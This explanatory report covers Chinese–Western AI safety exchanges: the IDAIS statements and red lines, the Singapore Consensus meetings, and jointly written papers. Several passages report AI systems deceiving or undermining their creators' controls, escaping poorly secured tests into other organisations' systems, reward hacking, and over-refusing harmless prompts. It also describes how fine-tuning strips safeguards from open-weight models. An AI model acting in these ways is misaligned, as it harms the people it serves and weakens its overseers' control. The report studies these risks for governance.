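The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) are invitation-only meetings where a few dozen people, mostly senior scientists from China and the West, discuss the most serious risks of AI for two to four days. At the end of each meeting, they sign a joint statement addressed to governments and AI developers.

### Who convenes the dialogues and who pays

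The computer scientists Yoshua Bengio, Andrew Yao, Stuart Russell and Ya-Qin Zhang started the International Dialogues on AI Safety in 2023. Bengio and Yao, who is at Tsinghua, have both won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing. Russell is at Berkeley, and Zhang, a former president of Baidu, founded Tsinghua's Institute for AI Industry Research. *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023), a press release from Russell's research centre, CHAI, lists the centre, the non-profit FAR AI and the Ditchley Foundation as partners for the first meeting.

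Fynn Heide and Conor McGurk then founded the Safe AI Forum, an American non-profit, which now runs the series. It takes no money from corporate AI laboratories, according to *International Dialogues on AI Safety*, the organisers' account of the first four meetings. In *SAFE Artificial Intelligence Forum Institute*, the Packard Foundation, an American charity, lists two grants for the dialogues, $300,000 in 2025 and $150,000 in 2026. These grants probably don't cover all of the Forum's staff, flights and hotels, so it likely has other donors, but it is unclear who they are.

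| Meeting | Dates | Partners | Main subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ditchley Park, near Oxford | 18–20 October 2023 | Russell's centre, FAR AI, Ditchley Foundation | Uncontrolled development of advanced AI |
| Beijing | 10–11 March 2024 | BAAI | Red lines |
| Venice | 5–8 September 2024 | Berggruen Institute | Safety as a global public good |
| Shanghai | 22–25 July 2025 | Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, Shanghai AI Lab | Deception by AI systems |
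| London | 17–19 April 2026 | Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative | Cyberattacks and biological misuse |

The organisers published the statement from the first meeting on 31 October, which some accounts give as the date of the meeting itself. The October dates in the table come from *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) by the ITU, the United Nations telecommunications agency.

None of the five meetings took place in the United States. Visas can't be the whole reason, because Chinese guests also need them for Britain and Italy, though neither country runs the American security checks that can last for months. In Shanghai, the two Chinese institutes gave the Forum the kind of local partner that China's law on foreign non-profits normally requires.

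Nineteen people signed the Ditchley statement, including four who worked in China. The organisers list 25 signatories in Beijing, about half of them from China, and 33 in Venice, about a third of them from China. The Beijing signatories included three leaders of BAAI and the chief executive of Zhipu, about a year before the US government put both organisations on the Entity List.

### The Beijing red lines

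At Ditchley, the signatories asked governments to make developers register any model above a certain level of ability, including open-source copies, and submit to independent audits. They also wanted developers to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety. They asked governments to define red lines and shut down any system that crossed one, along with all its copies, but didn't say where the lines should be.

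The Beijing meeting filled that gap. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) has five:

- An AI system should not be able to copy or improve itself, or create a system of similar ability, without explicit human approval and help.
- It should not take actions that unduly increase its own power and influence.
- It should not make people substantially better able to design weapons of mass destruction.
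- It should not be able to carry out, on its own, cyberattacks that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm.
- It should not be able to keep misleading its designers or regulators about whether it might cross any of the other lines.

Most of these lines concern a system's abilities, but the one on power concerns its actions. Developers can test for an ability before release, which makes the lines on abilities easier to enforce. Those lines are also stricter, because a model that could carry out a damaging cyberattack would cross the line even if its maker had trained it to refuse. The word "unduly" in the line on power is vague, and no test exists for how much influence is too much.

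To enforce the lines, the signatories proposed that countries register large training runs and let in foreign AI products only if the exporting country's rules met a global standard. The burden would be on developers to show that their systems would not cross a line.

### How the later statements changed

In Venice the group discussed how to tell when a model is close to a red line. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) proposes early-warning thresholds, which are levels of ability at which a model may be about to cross a red line. Once a model passes a threshold, its developer would have to write a safety case, a quantitative argument that would convince other scientists that the design is safe. Independent experts might then have to approve the safety case before any further training.

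The Venice signatories also asked governments and philanthropists to fund research on verification, the ways one country can check another's claims about its AI. If China promised not to train models above a certain size, for example, the United States would want proof, but China would not want American inspectors reading its code. The signatories suggested independent audits, software that records what a system did, and monitoring features built into AI chips. Most importantly for joint research, they asked states to treat safety as an area for cooperation, separate from their competition over AI's abilities.

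The Shanghai meeting dealt with AI systems that deceive their makers. According to Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025), earlier statements had mostly treated the danger as a future one, but the group now wrote that some systems already showed the ability and the tendency to undermine their creators' controls. It asked for safety checks before and after release, for red lines, with compliance that other countries can verify, and for research on systems that are safe by design. Yicai Global's *AI's Rapid Rise Demands Urgent Global Control, Chinese Turing Laureate Says* describes the group's statement as the first global call to keep AI under human control, although the Ditchley group had made much the same call almost two years earlier.

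The London statement differs most from the others. *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026), an article from Zhang's institute, Tsinghua AIR, prints it in English and Chinese. The signatories predicted that within a year, criminals and terrorists with very few resources would gain some cyberattack abilities that only states had possessed. They asked for tests before release and for delays if the tests found danger. These measures matter most for open-weight models, because developers cannot recall copies that people have downloaded. The signatories also asked governments to make DNA suppliers screen orders for dangerous sequences.

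The London text omitted the phrase "red lines" and the earlier request for a third of research budgets, and the signatories mentioned loss of control only briefly at the end. They wrote that some systems could already carry out attacks that once took specialists weeks, which comes close to conceding that AI had crossed the fourth Beijing line. They accepted that such systems exist, and their new proposals would limit who can use them, for example by checking users' identities.

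The change of subject probably also made agreement easier, since both governments fear terrorist attacks and neither has to admit that its own laboratories are the danger. The proposals still place demands on both sides. The delay on open-weight releases would affect Chinese companies most, since about 70% of the derivative models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing them, now build on Chinese ones, according to the research firm Trivium China's podcast *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It*. The Chinese text is slightly stronger in one place, where it calls on states to prevent these threats *together*. The English sentence calls on them only to commit to prevention, though the next paragraphs call for coordination.

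### Smaller meetings and Concordia AI's American visit

Most contact happens between the big meetings. In March 2026, Heide led a group from the Safe AI Forum to Tsinghua for a seminar with Yao and other researchers, according to Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026). In May, Chinese and Western scientists met again in Singapore to update the Singapore Consensus.

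The World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai has become the main yearly occasion for such meetings in China. Concordia AI holds its safety forum there, and smaller events take place nearby. In 2025 Concordia ran a workshop on early warning and crisis coordination with the Carnegie Endowment, two Oxford groups and two Tsinghua centres. Participants could use what they heard but not say who said it, which makes it easier for a company employee or government adviser to speak frankly. It also means outsiders can't tell what the workshop achieved.

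Concordia's staff travelled to the United States in autumn 2026. In *Chinese AI Safety Group Visits Bay Area to Discuss Risks*, Maxwell (2026) relays a Politico report that they briefed employees, including technical staff, at OpenAI's San Francisco headquarters on China's approach to AI safety. They also met technology companies in New York and Washington and attended an invitation-only AI conference in Berkeley. Google DeepMind has joined discussions that Concordia hosted.

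Kwan Yee Ng, who leads Concordia's international work, said the Americans particularly wanted to know whether China would consider slowing the development of advanced AI if the United States did the same. They also asked how seriously Chinese companies take the risks. An American official who asked the first question would seem to be making an offer, and a Chinese official could not answer without instructions, but an engineer at OpenAI can ask Ng because her answer would not commit anyone to anything.

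When Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed in September that American laboratories slow their pace, the state newspaper China Daily called the proposal a "self-serving bid for profit", according to Trivium China. Kendra Schaefer, who leads Trivium's technology research, thinks Beijing takes AI risk seriously but will not accept that Chinese progress is the problem. She would probably advise the engineers at OpenAI not to expect a deal in which both sides simply slow down.

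### The official dialogue

American and Chinese officials held one round of talks on AI, in Geneva in May 2024, two months after the scientists' Beijing meeting. No second round followed for two years, though in November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control of any decision to use nuclear weapons. MIRI, a Berkeley non-profit that considers advanced AI extremely dangerous, cites that agreement in *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026). The agreement covers military command, which the Beijing red lines do not, so official talks have not simply followed the scientists' agenda.

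Presidents Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026, a month after the London dialogue, and their governments agreed to start new talks on AI. Just before the summit, OpenAI backed creating a US-led global AI governance body that would include China, according to Fox Business' *OpenAI backs creation of global AI governance body led by the U.S*. The Venice signatories had asked for an international body in 2024, though without an American lead.

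Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* (2026) counts the talks among the summit's most important results but expects trouble. It argues that neither government has a body that can both test models and make national security decisions. Without one, the leaders' support creates "a channel rather than a process". For example, officials might agree to tell each other about dangerous models but then find that nobody on either side has the authority to decide which models are dangerous.

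After Xi's visit to Washington in September, Axios reported that the United States had announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with the next exchange due by November. Beijing's statement called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to Reuters. Roytburg (2026) writes in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* that the two countries had just held their first AI dialogue, but the Geneva round came earlier, so the new one was at most the first of Trump's second term. Trivium China expected the official dialogue to start in November, but it is unclear whether that session took place.

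The official agenda now resembles the scientists' in one respect. In London, the scientists asked the leading AI countries to share warnings about AI-enabled attacks. Five months later the two governments announced an incident channel, though there is no public evidence that the London statement led to it. Several incidents disclosed over the summer, in which AI models broke out of poorly secured tests and into other organisations' systems, would have given officials enough reason on their own to set one up.

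### Looking for the statements' effects

The clearest likely effect of the dialogues is in the work of Shanghai AI Lab. In July 2025 the lab and Concordia AI published a framework for managing severe risks from general-purpose models, with red lines and early-warning indicators. It covers cyberattacks, biological and chemical risks, uncontrolled AI research by AI, self-replication and deception, which match four of the five Beijing red lines. It also covers persuasion and collusion between AI systems, which are not on the Beijing list. A companion report gives the results of testing 18 leading models against the indicators.

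Ten months earlier, two of the laboratory's scientists, Lu Chaochao and Yang Chao, had signed the Venice statement, which proposed early-warning thresholds. But the laboratory's director, Zhou Bowen, had suggested yellow and red lines in July 2024, before the Venice meeting. Western companies had used similar thresholds in their safety policies since 2023, and the Venice signatories acknowledged building on them. The dialogues may have helped bring the idea to Shanghai, but the laboratory could also have taken it directly from Anthropic's published policy.

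At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, Concordia AI called for international red lines and suggested drawing on the Beijing dialogue. Sixteen companies at the summit promised to set thresholds beyond which a model's risks would be intolerable. One was Zhipu, whose chief executive had signed the Beijing statement two months before. No one from the other fifteen had signed it, which suggests that the companies would have made the promise without the dialogue.

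Chinese officials now use some of the same language, though they don't always mean the same thing. Premier Li Qiang said in 2025 that AI should be an international public good. He was talking mostly about giving poorer countries access to the technology, whereas the Venice signatories had meant safety research. Xi opened the Shanghai conference in July 2026, according to Jiemian's *Chair's Statement of the 2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference* (2026). DigiChina's *Forum*, a discussion among China specialists run from Stanford, identifies his speech as his first known mention of losing control of AI, but adds that he may not have meant what safety researchers mean by it. An essay published the day before in the Communist Party's main theory journal suggested a broader worry, that people would lose their judgement and power in a world full of AI.

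China's main cybersecurity standards committee has also addressed the subject of the first red line. MIRI cites the 2026 edition of the committee's AI Safety Governance Framework for its discussion of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better versions of themselves. Zheng Nanning, an engineer who briefed the Politburo on AI in April 2025, publicly warned of the same danger three months later. He is not on the organisers' lists of signatories, so the idea reached the leadership by at least one route other than the dialogues.

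The more expensive requests have not been met. No leading developer appears to have committed a third of its research budget to safety. The London signatories wanted delays and testing written into a legal compact because they thought voluntary promises alone were not enough. *Around 400 researchers call for international body to enforce safety standards* (2026) reports that the six American companies that signed a White House accord in September 2026 accepted voluntary measures with no formal enforcement. In October, the roughly 400 researchers, including Hinton and Bengio, published an open letter asking for an international body to oversee how companies contain models capable of cyberattacks.

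### Whether the signatories have any power

A professor's signature does not bind Google or the Chinese government. The organisers' lists for the first three meetings include only one person from a leading Western AI company, Sam Bowman of Anthropic, who signed in Venice. Nobody from OpenAI, Google or Meta is listed. More people from Chinese companies are listed, including ByteDance's head of research, but nobody from DeepSeek or Alibaba.

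Defenders of the dialogues answer that the signatories can reach people in power. After the Beijing meeting, they presented the red lines to senior Chinese officials and chief executives. Around the time of the Shanghai meeting, Hinton and Yao met Chen Jining, the city's party secretary and a member of the Politburo. Some signatories also run relevant bodies. Lam Kwok-Yan heads Singapore's AI Safety Institute, and Sebastian Hallensleben chairs a European committee that writes AI standards.

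It is hard to judge how much the meetings with officials achieved. The organisers report that officials in Beijing "expressed enthusiasm", but officials tend to be polite to famous visitors. The Chinese accounts of Hinton's meetings don't mention which dangers he raised. *International AI safety dialogues* (Guest, Aird and Heide, 2023) describes such events as a promising way to reduce large-scale risks, but one of the three writers now runs the Safe AI Forum.

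There is better evidence for slower influence within China. The Carnegie Endowment describes the founding of CnAISDA, China's counterpart to the Western safety institutes, as a victory for a group of Chinese policy advisers who had long warned of catastrophic risks, and as an example of safety ideas from abroad gaining acceptance in a different political system. Yao and his Tsinghua colleague Xue Lan, who signed several of the statements, spoke at the association's first large public event. Such people advise the Chinese government and work at the institutions that carry out its AI policy, so what they learn abroad can reach policymakers directly.

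American signatories have no comparable position. Russell and Dawn Song teach at a university, while the strongest models belong to companies that sent no one to most of the meetings. Concordia's visit to OpenAI may therefore have done more than another statement could, since it reached people who work on the models.

The guests also agree more readily than their colleagues would, because the organisers invite people who already take extreme risks seriously. Five joint statements therefore show that such people exist in both countries, but not how common they are. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, did not sign the October letter and thinks the recent incidents were mostly engineering failures. Many Chinese engineers may agree with him. A dialogue that included them would probably produce a weaker statement, but governments would learn more from it about what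 the field as a whole would accept.

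## Singapore and Hong Kong as meeting places

Singapore's government has invited AI researchers from around the world to meet there since 2023. The best-known result is the Singapore Consensus, a list of AI safety research priorities that people from China, the West and elsewhere agreed on in 2025 and updated in 2026. Hong Kong is closer to China's main laboratories, and most Westerners can enter it just as easily, but there is much less evidence of safety researchers meeting there.

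### A safety meeting during ICLR

The machine learning conference ICLR met in Singapore from 24 to 28 April 2025. The government ran a week of other AI events in parallel, according to Smart Nation Singapore's programme page, *Singapore AI Research Week*. One was the second Singapore Conference on AI (SCAI), which dealt with safety that year. Smart Nation Singapore's *Singapore AI Research Week 2025* lists it on Saturday 26 April.

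Scheduling meetings around ICLR saved people a trip. A Tsinghua professor with a paper at the conference already had a flight, a hotel room and her university's permission to travel, so an extra hour of meetings on a Saturday took little extra effort. FAR AI, the safety non-profit that helped with the first of the International Dialogues, also held an alignment workshop on 23 April, the day before ICLR opened. More than 150 researchers came, according to *Singapore Alignment Workshop 2025*.

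*Singapore Alignment Workshop* lists talks by Jiaming Ji of Peking University on deceptive alignment, where a model only appears to share its developers' aims, and by Yinpeng Dong of Tsinghua on training models to reason about safety before they answer. Eight of the workshop's speakers, including Bengio, also contributed to the Singapore Consensus three days later, but Ji and Dong did not. The two events therefore involved partly different Chinese researchers, and the workshop was the better place to hear new results.

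The Saturday meeting had more than 100 participants from 11 countries. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025) names 106 individual contributors, 13 of them at Chinese organisations. Six are at Tsinghua, two each at Shanghai AI Lab, the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Concordia AI, and one, Juntao Dai, at BAAI. Dai was able to discuss open research with Americans even though the US had added BAAI to its Entity List a month earlier. The contributors also included people from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Britain's AI Security Institute, but nobody from a company based in China.

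### How the text came about

The participants had little time to write anything together. According to the programme (SCAI, 2025), they had 90 minutes on building safe systems, 90 on assessing risks, an hour on controlling AI and an hour in small groups.

A planning committee of eight had prepared a draft. Its members were Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell, Dawn Song, Max Tegmark of MIT, Tegan Maharaj of Mila, Luke Ong of Nanyang Technological University in Singapore, and Xue Lan and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua. They started from the first International AI Safety Report and about a dozen other reviews and lists of research priorities. Most of these were Western, including those from Anthropic, OpenAI and Britain's institute. One exception, cited only as "Ji", is almost certainly an alignment survey led by Peking University, with some authors in Hong Kong.

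The committee sent the draft to everyone attending and revised it several times after written and in-person comments. The final version came out on 8 May, twelve days after the meeting. Contributors took part as individuals, so listing BAAI and OpenAI staff does not mean that either organisation endorsed the text.

This process favours agreement. If a hundred people comment on a draft meant to record "broad consensus", they will probably remove whatever any large group strongly opposes. The committee also limited the text to technical research and left out AI policy, where the two governments disagree most. Tegmark said the Paris summit in February 2025, where the United States and Britain refused to sign the joint declaration, had given the false impression that people disagree about safety (Davies, 2025, *There is a global consensus for AI safety despite Paris Summit backlash*). He also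 said companies could share their safety concerns in Singapore without sharing their "secret sauce".

### Three research areas

Risk assessment measures how likely and how serious a harm is. One open problem is how an outside auditor can test a model when neither side trusts the other. Song and colleagues want the auditor to have no direct access to the model's parameters, which could leak. They also want to keep the exact tests from the developer, which could train the model to pass them. One possible design is a sealed computer that takes in the model and the tests and releases only the scores. Methods for doing this securely exist, but researchers still have to work out how much access each kind of test needs, and engineers have to build the systems. If they succeed, a British institute could test an unreleased Alibaba model without either side handing over anything secret.

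**Development** covers how to specify what a system should do, build it that way and check the result. One hard problem is making safeguards last in open-weight models, which anyone can download and alter. Developers train these models to refuse dangerous requests, but users can train them further on harmful examples. Song and colleagues report that a few dozen steps of this extra training are often enough to undo the best existing protections. Researchers might do better by changing what a model learns at the start, or by teaching it harmless but false information about dangerous subjects. Chinese companies release many of the most widely used open-weight models, so a Western group with a working method would have good reason to want those companies to adopt it.

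**Control** means monitoring a running system and intervening when something goes wrong. One proposal is to build features into computer chips that let the owner of a data centre see who is running what, where and on how much hardware. Two governments could use these features for the kind of verification that participants in the Venice dialogue had called for. But American companies design most of the advanced chips, and Chinese officials distrust such features. In July 2025, three months after the meeting, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged security holes in chips it sold to China. Chinese and American scientists can agree that the engineering problem matters but disagree about who should have access to the results.

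### The 2026 meeting

The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) organised the second meeting, which ran from 17 to 19 May 2026 (IMDA, *International Scientific Exchange 2026*). In July, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) added a fourth research area, societal resilience, which covers ways to limit the damage when prevention fails, such as patching critical software faster and sharing reports of serious incidents.

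They also wrote a companion report on AI agents, which sets out ten principles. One, called least privilege, is to give an agent only the access it needs for its task, so an agent that books flights can't read the payroll. The report compares rules in the United States, China, Singapore and the EU, and draws on what developers say they already do. It is more practical than a list of research topics because a company can compare its methods with a competitor's.

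Chinese participants had a larger role in 2026. In 2025, two of the eight planning committee members and none of the five writing coordinators worked in China. In 2026, Chinese organisations held five of the fourteen steering committee seats, and two of the seven writing coordinators came from Concordia AI. One of those two, Oskar Galeev, was a lead writer.

The Chinese companies Alibaba, Ant Group, ByteDance and Huawei had contributors, as did Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. More of the leading Western companies therefore took part in Singapore than in the early International Dialogues. DeepSeek had no listed contributors in either year.

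### What Singapore offers

Neither side needs much paperwork to get in. Chinese citizens, Americans and most Europeans can all make short visits without a visa.

Singapore has its own reasons to invite both Chinese and Western researchers. Teo (2026), in *Opening Speech by Minister Josephine Teo at the International Scientific Exchange*, said that Singapore can't outspend the biggest investors in AI and hopes to attract companies and researchers by being a place that uses it responsibly. She also worried that small countries would depend on foreign systems they can't inspect. *In Singapore, AI safety was never off the table* (Damazo-Santos, 2025) describes the country as a neutral hub. Its neutrality is partly a business strategy, which may make it more dependable, since Singapore would lose money and influence if either side stopped coming.

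Singapore can contribute technical work as well as host meetings. The government has made the Digital Trust Centre its national AI safety institute, according to Singapore AISI. The institute and its South Korean counterpart have tested whether AI agents can finish routine office tasks without leaking data (Singapore AISI, 2026). Singapore's institute also belongs to an international network that includes the American and British institutes and that China has not joined. It is therefore one of the few institutes that could in principle run the same test with both Chinese and Western partners.

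Officials at the Infocomm Media Development Authority write in *Strengthening global AI Safety* that China joined Singapore's regional red-teaming challenge, in which people try to make AI models misbehave. The other countries they name are all Asian, so this was not joint work between China and the West.

Several groups keep researchers in contact between the big meetings. In December 2024, Concordia AI and the AI Verify Foundation, a local body that promotes AI testing, held a closed workshop on safety testing in Singapore. More than 20 people from at least six countries came. Concordia AI later worked with the Safe AI Forum and the Singapore AI Safety Hub on a workshop about what the 2025 *Singapore Consensus on AI Safety Priorities* had missed. The Hub's founder, Miro Plueckebaum, also worked at the Oxford institute that later co-hosted the London dialogue, according to SCAI (2025).

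In January 2026, while the AAAI conference was in Singapore, Concordia ran an afternoon event that included a presentation of Shanghai AI Lab's framework for managing severe risks (SGInnovate's *Frontier AI Safety in 2026*). Singapore's government supported the event, as it had the workshop on the Consensus.

### Hong Kong

Hong Kong has strong universities that teach in English and employ many people who trained in the West or on the mainland. A researcher in Shenzhen can reach one of them by train in under an hour. But apart from the alignment survey, there is little published evidence of what these universities contribute to joint safety work.

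*Bridging the divide* (Chik, 2026) reports that AI developers and entrepreneurs met in Hong Kong in July 2026 to discuss working together across borders. This is the best-documented recent meeting, though it was not about safety. Pak-Sun Ting, who runs the Hong Kong AI company Votee AI, called scientific cooperation a "small undercurrent" against geopolitics and said his company would work with others as long as governments allowed it.

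American export law used to make Hong Kong more useful as an intermediary. The United States treated the city as a separate destination from the mainland, so a laboratory there could receive some American technology without the licence that one in Shenzhen would have needed. When Beijing imposed a national security law on the city in June 2020, the Commerce Department suspended this special treatment, and in July President Trump ordered his government to end it. That December the department stopped listing Hong Kong as a separate destination in its export rules.

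The same rules now apply to Americans sending unpublished, controlled software to universities in Hong Kong and in mainland China. Open research is exempt in both places, so the change had little effect on joint papers, but it removed the main legal reason to run a project in Hong Kong instead of Beijing.

Politics also makes Hong Kong's government a weaker host. The US Treasury put John Lee, now the city's chief executive, on its SDN sanctions list in 2020. American participants could still attend a university workshop, but their lawyers might object to a conference that his office organised. Some Western researchers may also be wary of Hong Kong's national security law, which covers acts committed outside the city.

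Hong Kong is also a poor place to test American models, because OpenAI and Anthropic don't offer their services there. Both do in Singapore, though Anthropic bars Chinese-owned companies.

### What a third country changes

Meeting in Singapore or Hong Kong avoids obstacles tied to the location, such as the need for an American visa, but not those tied to a particular person, employer or source of funding.

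| Obstacle | In Singapore | In Hong Kong |
|---|---|---|
| American visa and security check | Gone | Gone |
| Return to the US for Chinese citizens who live there | Remains, since they may need a new visa | Remains |
| Chinese employer's permission, or an exit ban | Remains | Remains, and mainland residents need a special travel permit |
| Entity List | Remains for staff of listed institutions | Remains, and the city itself counts as China |
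| SDN list | Remains for American participants | Remains for American participants |
| US funding bans on Chinese partners | Remain | Remain |
| China's rules on foreign charity money | Mostly gone if the charity spends the money there | Mostly gone if the charity spends the money there |

The Entity List is the easiest of these to misunderstand, because meeting abroad doesn't relax its restrictions. If a Berkeley researcher gives a BAAI engineer unpublished American code in Singapore, the same licence rules apply as if she had emailed it to Beijing.

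Chinese exit rules also apply to trips to Hong Kong, because China's exit and entry law counts travel there from the mainland as an exit. A researcher whom the government has barred from going abroad, or whose company holds all her travel documents, therefore can't go to Hong Kong instead.

China's law on foreign non-profits applies only on the mainland, so a London foundation could pay a university in Singapore or Hong Kong to employ a Chinese researcher there without involving the mainland police. This would suit a postdoc better than a professor, because the researcher would have to move.

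Meeting in other countries also avoids the need for an American visa, as it did for the London dialogue and the official talks in Geneva. But Chinese participants need visas for Britain and Switzerland, so Singapore is simpler.

### Joint work or joint documents

SCAI's *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* lists "international research collaboration" among its aims. There is little to show for that aim so far. Two meetings have produced three reports, but there seems to be no public list of projects that Chinese and Western groups started as a result, and nobody appears to have counted papers by people who met there.

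The reports also cover so much of technical safety research that almost anyone in the field could find their own work in them. A professor at Tsinghua and one at Berkeley can both endorse the list and continue their existing projects. Agreement on ten problems to solve first, with people assigned to each, would have been harder to reach but more useful. The 2026 report also points to a limit of research priorities, stating that developers could have prevented many recent incidents with existing methods.

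Supporters can answer that agreement has to come before joint projects, and that a year is a short time to design, fund and publish a study. They can also point to the change between the two meetings. Chinese companies came to the second, and a Beijing-based organisation helped write its reports. Both suggest that the Chinese side found the first meeting worthwhile, although companies also attend such events for publicity.

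Meetings in Singapore have brought together people who would have had trouble meeting in San Francisco, including engineers from competing companies, and given them a common vocabulary for their problems. This contact is valuable, but there isn't yet evidence that it has led to joint research. Participants have discussed problems for a day and commented on drafts, while doing research together takes months of shared code, failed experiments and arguments about results.

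Funding could change this. Teo said in May 2026 that she was encouraged by offers to fund research on the agreed priorities, and hoped the projects would "move us from dialogue to action". She did not say who had made the offers or how much they were worth. If the funders pay for teams with members from both sides, a university in Singapore could employ a postdoc from Shanghai and another from Toronto to build the auditing system that the 2025 text called for. If they give separate grants to groups working in their own countries, the money will support more safety research but won't by itself create new ties.

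## Papers and reports written together

Writing a paper with a foreign colleague takes much longer than commenting on a draft at the Singapore meetings. The title page usually gives some idea of who led the work and where everyone was based.

### The Peking University survey

In October 2023 a group led from Peking University published *AI Alignment* (Ji, Qiu and colleagues, 2023), a long introduction to alignment research for beginners. The group also set up a website with tutorials and has revised the text several times. The February 2024 revision has 24 authors. Sixteen worked at Peking University, two at Cambridge, two at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, and one each at Carnegie Mellon and the University of Southern California. The other two, Kwan Yee Ng and Brian Tse, listed no affiliation, but both are at Concordia AI, which Tse founded.

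The four co-first authors and the corresponding author, Yaodong Yang, were all at Peking University. Peking University therefore ran the project, and the four people at Western universities contributed to it. The title page doesn't show who wrote which chapter.

Ji and colleagues divide the field into forward and backward alignment. Forward alignment means training a system to behave as people intend. Backward alignment means gathering evidence about whether the training worked, and governing the system so that any remaining misalignment does less harm. For example, a company might train a chatbot to refuse to help with poisons (forward alignment). Testers then try to trick it into helping, and the company uses the results to decide whether to release it (backward alignment). The results also feed into the next round of training, so Ji and colleagues call the whole process the alignment cycle.

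Forward alignment has two branches. One is learning from feedback, in which, for example, people compare pairs of answers and the system learns to give the kind they prefer. The other is learning under distribution shift, which is meant to keep a system behaving well in situations unlike its training. Backward alignment covers assurance, such as safety tests and looking inside a model for the causes of its behaviour, and governance by states, companies and outside bodies.

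The survey includes an example of why training alone isn't enough. In the video game CoinRun, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always sat at the end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent often ran to the end of the level anyway. It had learned a goal that matched the intended one only while the coin stayed in its usual place. Ji and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation and stress that it can happen even when the training reward is correct. A developer would find the fault only by testing the agent in a changed level.

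Reward hacking is a different fault, in which the reward is a poor measure of what people want. For instance, a system that learns from human ratings may learn to write wrong answers that raters find convincing. Ji and colleagues add that raters can be biased or careless, and that some tasks are too hard for people to judge.

They also list four aims for an aligned system, which they abbreviate as RICE:

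- **Robustness:** it keeps working safely in unusual conditions or under attack.
- **Interpretability:** people can understand how it reaches its decisions.
- **Controllability:** people can direct it and stop it.
- **Ethicality:** it respects human values.

The survey is evidence that some Chinese researchers shared Western researchers' concerns early on. Ji and colleagues treat human extinction as a serious possibility and cite a poll in which 36% of language researchers thought AI could cause a catastrophe as bad as nuclear war this century. They warn that such results may depend on the question's wording. Governance, where the two governments disagree most, takes up about five of the survey's roughly sixty pages.

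Later researchers have used the survey's terms, though not always in the same sense. *A Statistical Case Against Empirical Human-AI Alignment* (2025) credits Ji and colleagues with the distinction but defines backward alignment as changing a trained model's parameters during or after its release. In the original scheme, retraining a released model would be another round of forward alignment, because backward alignment mainly produces evidence and rules. *Interactionless Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still uses both "backward alignment" and RICE. It proposes storing a system's safety goals separately from the system, so that hospitals or law firms could inspect and reuse them. These are only two papers, but the planners of the Singapore Consensus also seem to have used the survey as a starting point.

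It is unclear whether the 24 authors have written together again as a group, but several have stayed in contact with Western researchers. Ji spoke at the Singapore alignment workshop in April 2025, and Ng helped write the International AI Safety Report. Juntao Dai, who was at Peking University when he worked on the survey, contributed to the Singapore Consensus as a BAAI staff member.

### TrustLLM

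In *TrustLLM*, Sun, Huang and colleagues (2024) compared 16 language models on more than 30 datasets to find out how far people can trust the models. They posted the first version of the paper in January 2024 and the sixth that September.

TrustLLM draws on a review of about 600 papers to identify eight qualities of a trustworthy model. It tests models for truthfulness, safety, fairness, robustness, privacy and machine ethics, but leaves out transparency and accountability because they are hard to measure.

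Some tests have a correct answer, such as whether a sentence contains a stereotype, and the score is the share the model gets right. In others the model writes freely. Depending on the test, the researchers judged these answers with a search for key words such as those in a refusal, a smaller model trained to classify answers, or GPT-4 or ChatGPT. GPT-4 was also one of the models tested, so it may have favoured answers like its own.

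The safety tests include both dangerous and harmless prompts, because a model that refused everything would otherwise look perfect. One of Meta's Llama 2 models refused 57% of the harmless prompts. Huang, Sun and colleagues call such models "overly aligned" in *Position*, the version they presented at the 2024 ICML conference in Vienna.

Models that were better at language tasks in general also tended to be more trustworthy. Closed models, which users can reach only through the developer, mostly did better than open-weight ones, though Llama 2 beat them on many tasks. No model recognised stereotypes well, and GPT-4, the best, was right only 65% of the time.

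The tests included Chinese models such as Baidu's ERNIE and ChatGLM, an early relative of Zhipu's GLM models. According to Sun and colleagues, ERNIE was among the models that classified stereotypes well and also tended to reject them more reliably. *XTRUST* (2024), a multilingual benchmark, points out that earlier research on trustworthiness, including TrustLLM, mostly used English. A Chinese company may do most of its safety training in Chinese, so English tests can miss how its model treats most of its users. GPT-4 still led on most of XTRUST's measures.

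TrustLLM is harder to classify as a Chinese-Western collaboration than the survey is. The March 2024 version has about 70 authors at 45 institutions. None of these is a mainland Chinese university, but two authors worked at Microsoft Research Asia in Beijing. The paper lists 14 authors as major contributors, and neither of the two in Beijing is among them. Most of the remaining authors appear in roughly alphabetical order by first name, which usually means that they advised or did a smaller share of the work.

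Lichao Sun ran the TrustLLM project from Lehigh University in Pennsylvania, together with Yue Huang of the University of Notre Dame. Huang and four other authors were visiting students at a Lehigh laboratory, from Notre Dame, Cambridge and CISPA, a German research centre for computer security. Whether TrustLLM counts as a US–China paper depends on how one classifies Microsoft's Beijing laboratory. Some authors may well have studied in China, but title pages don't list where authors studied, and names are a poor guide to it.

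### The 2025 successor

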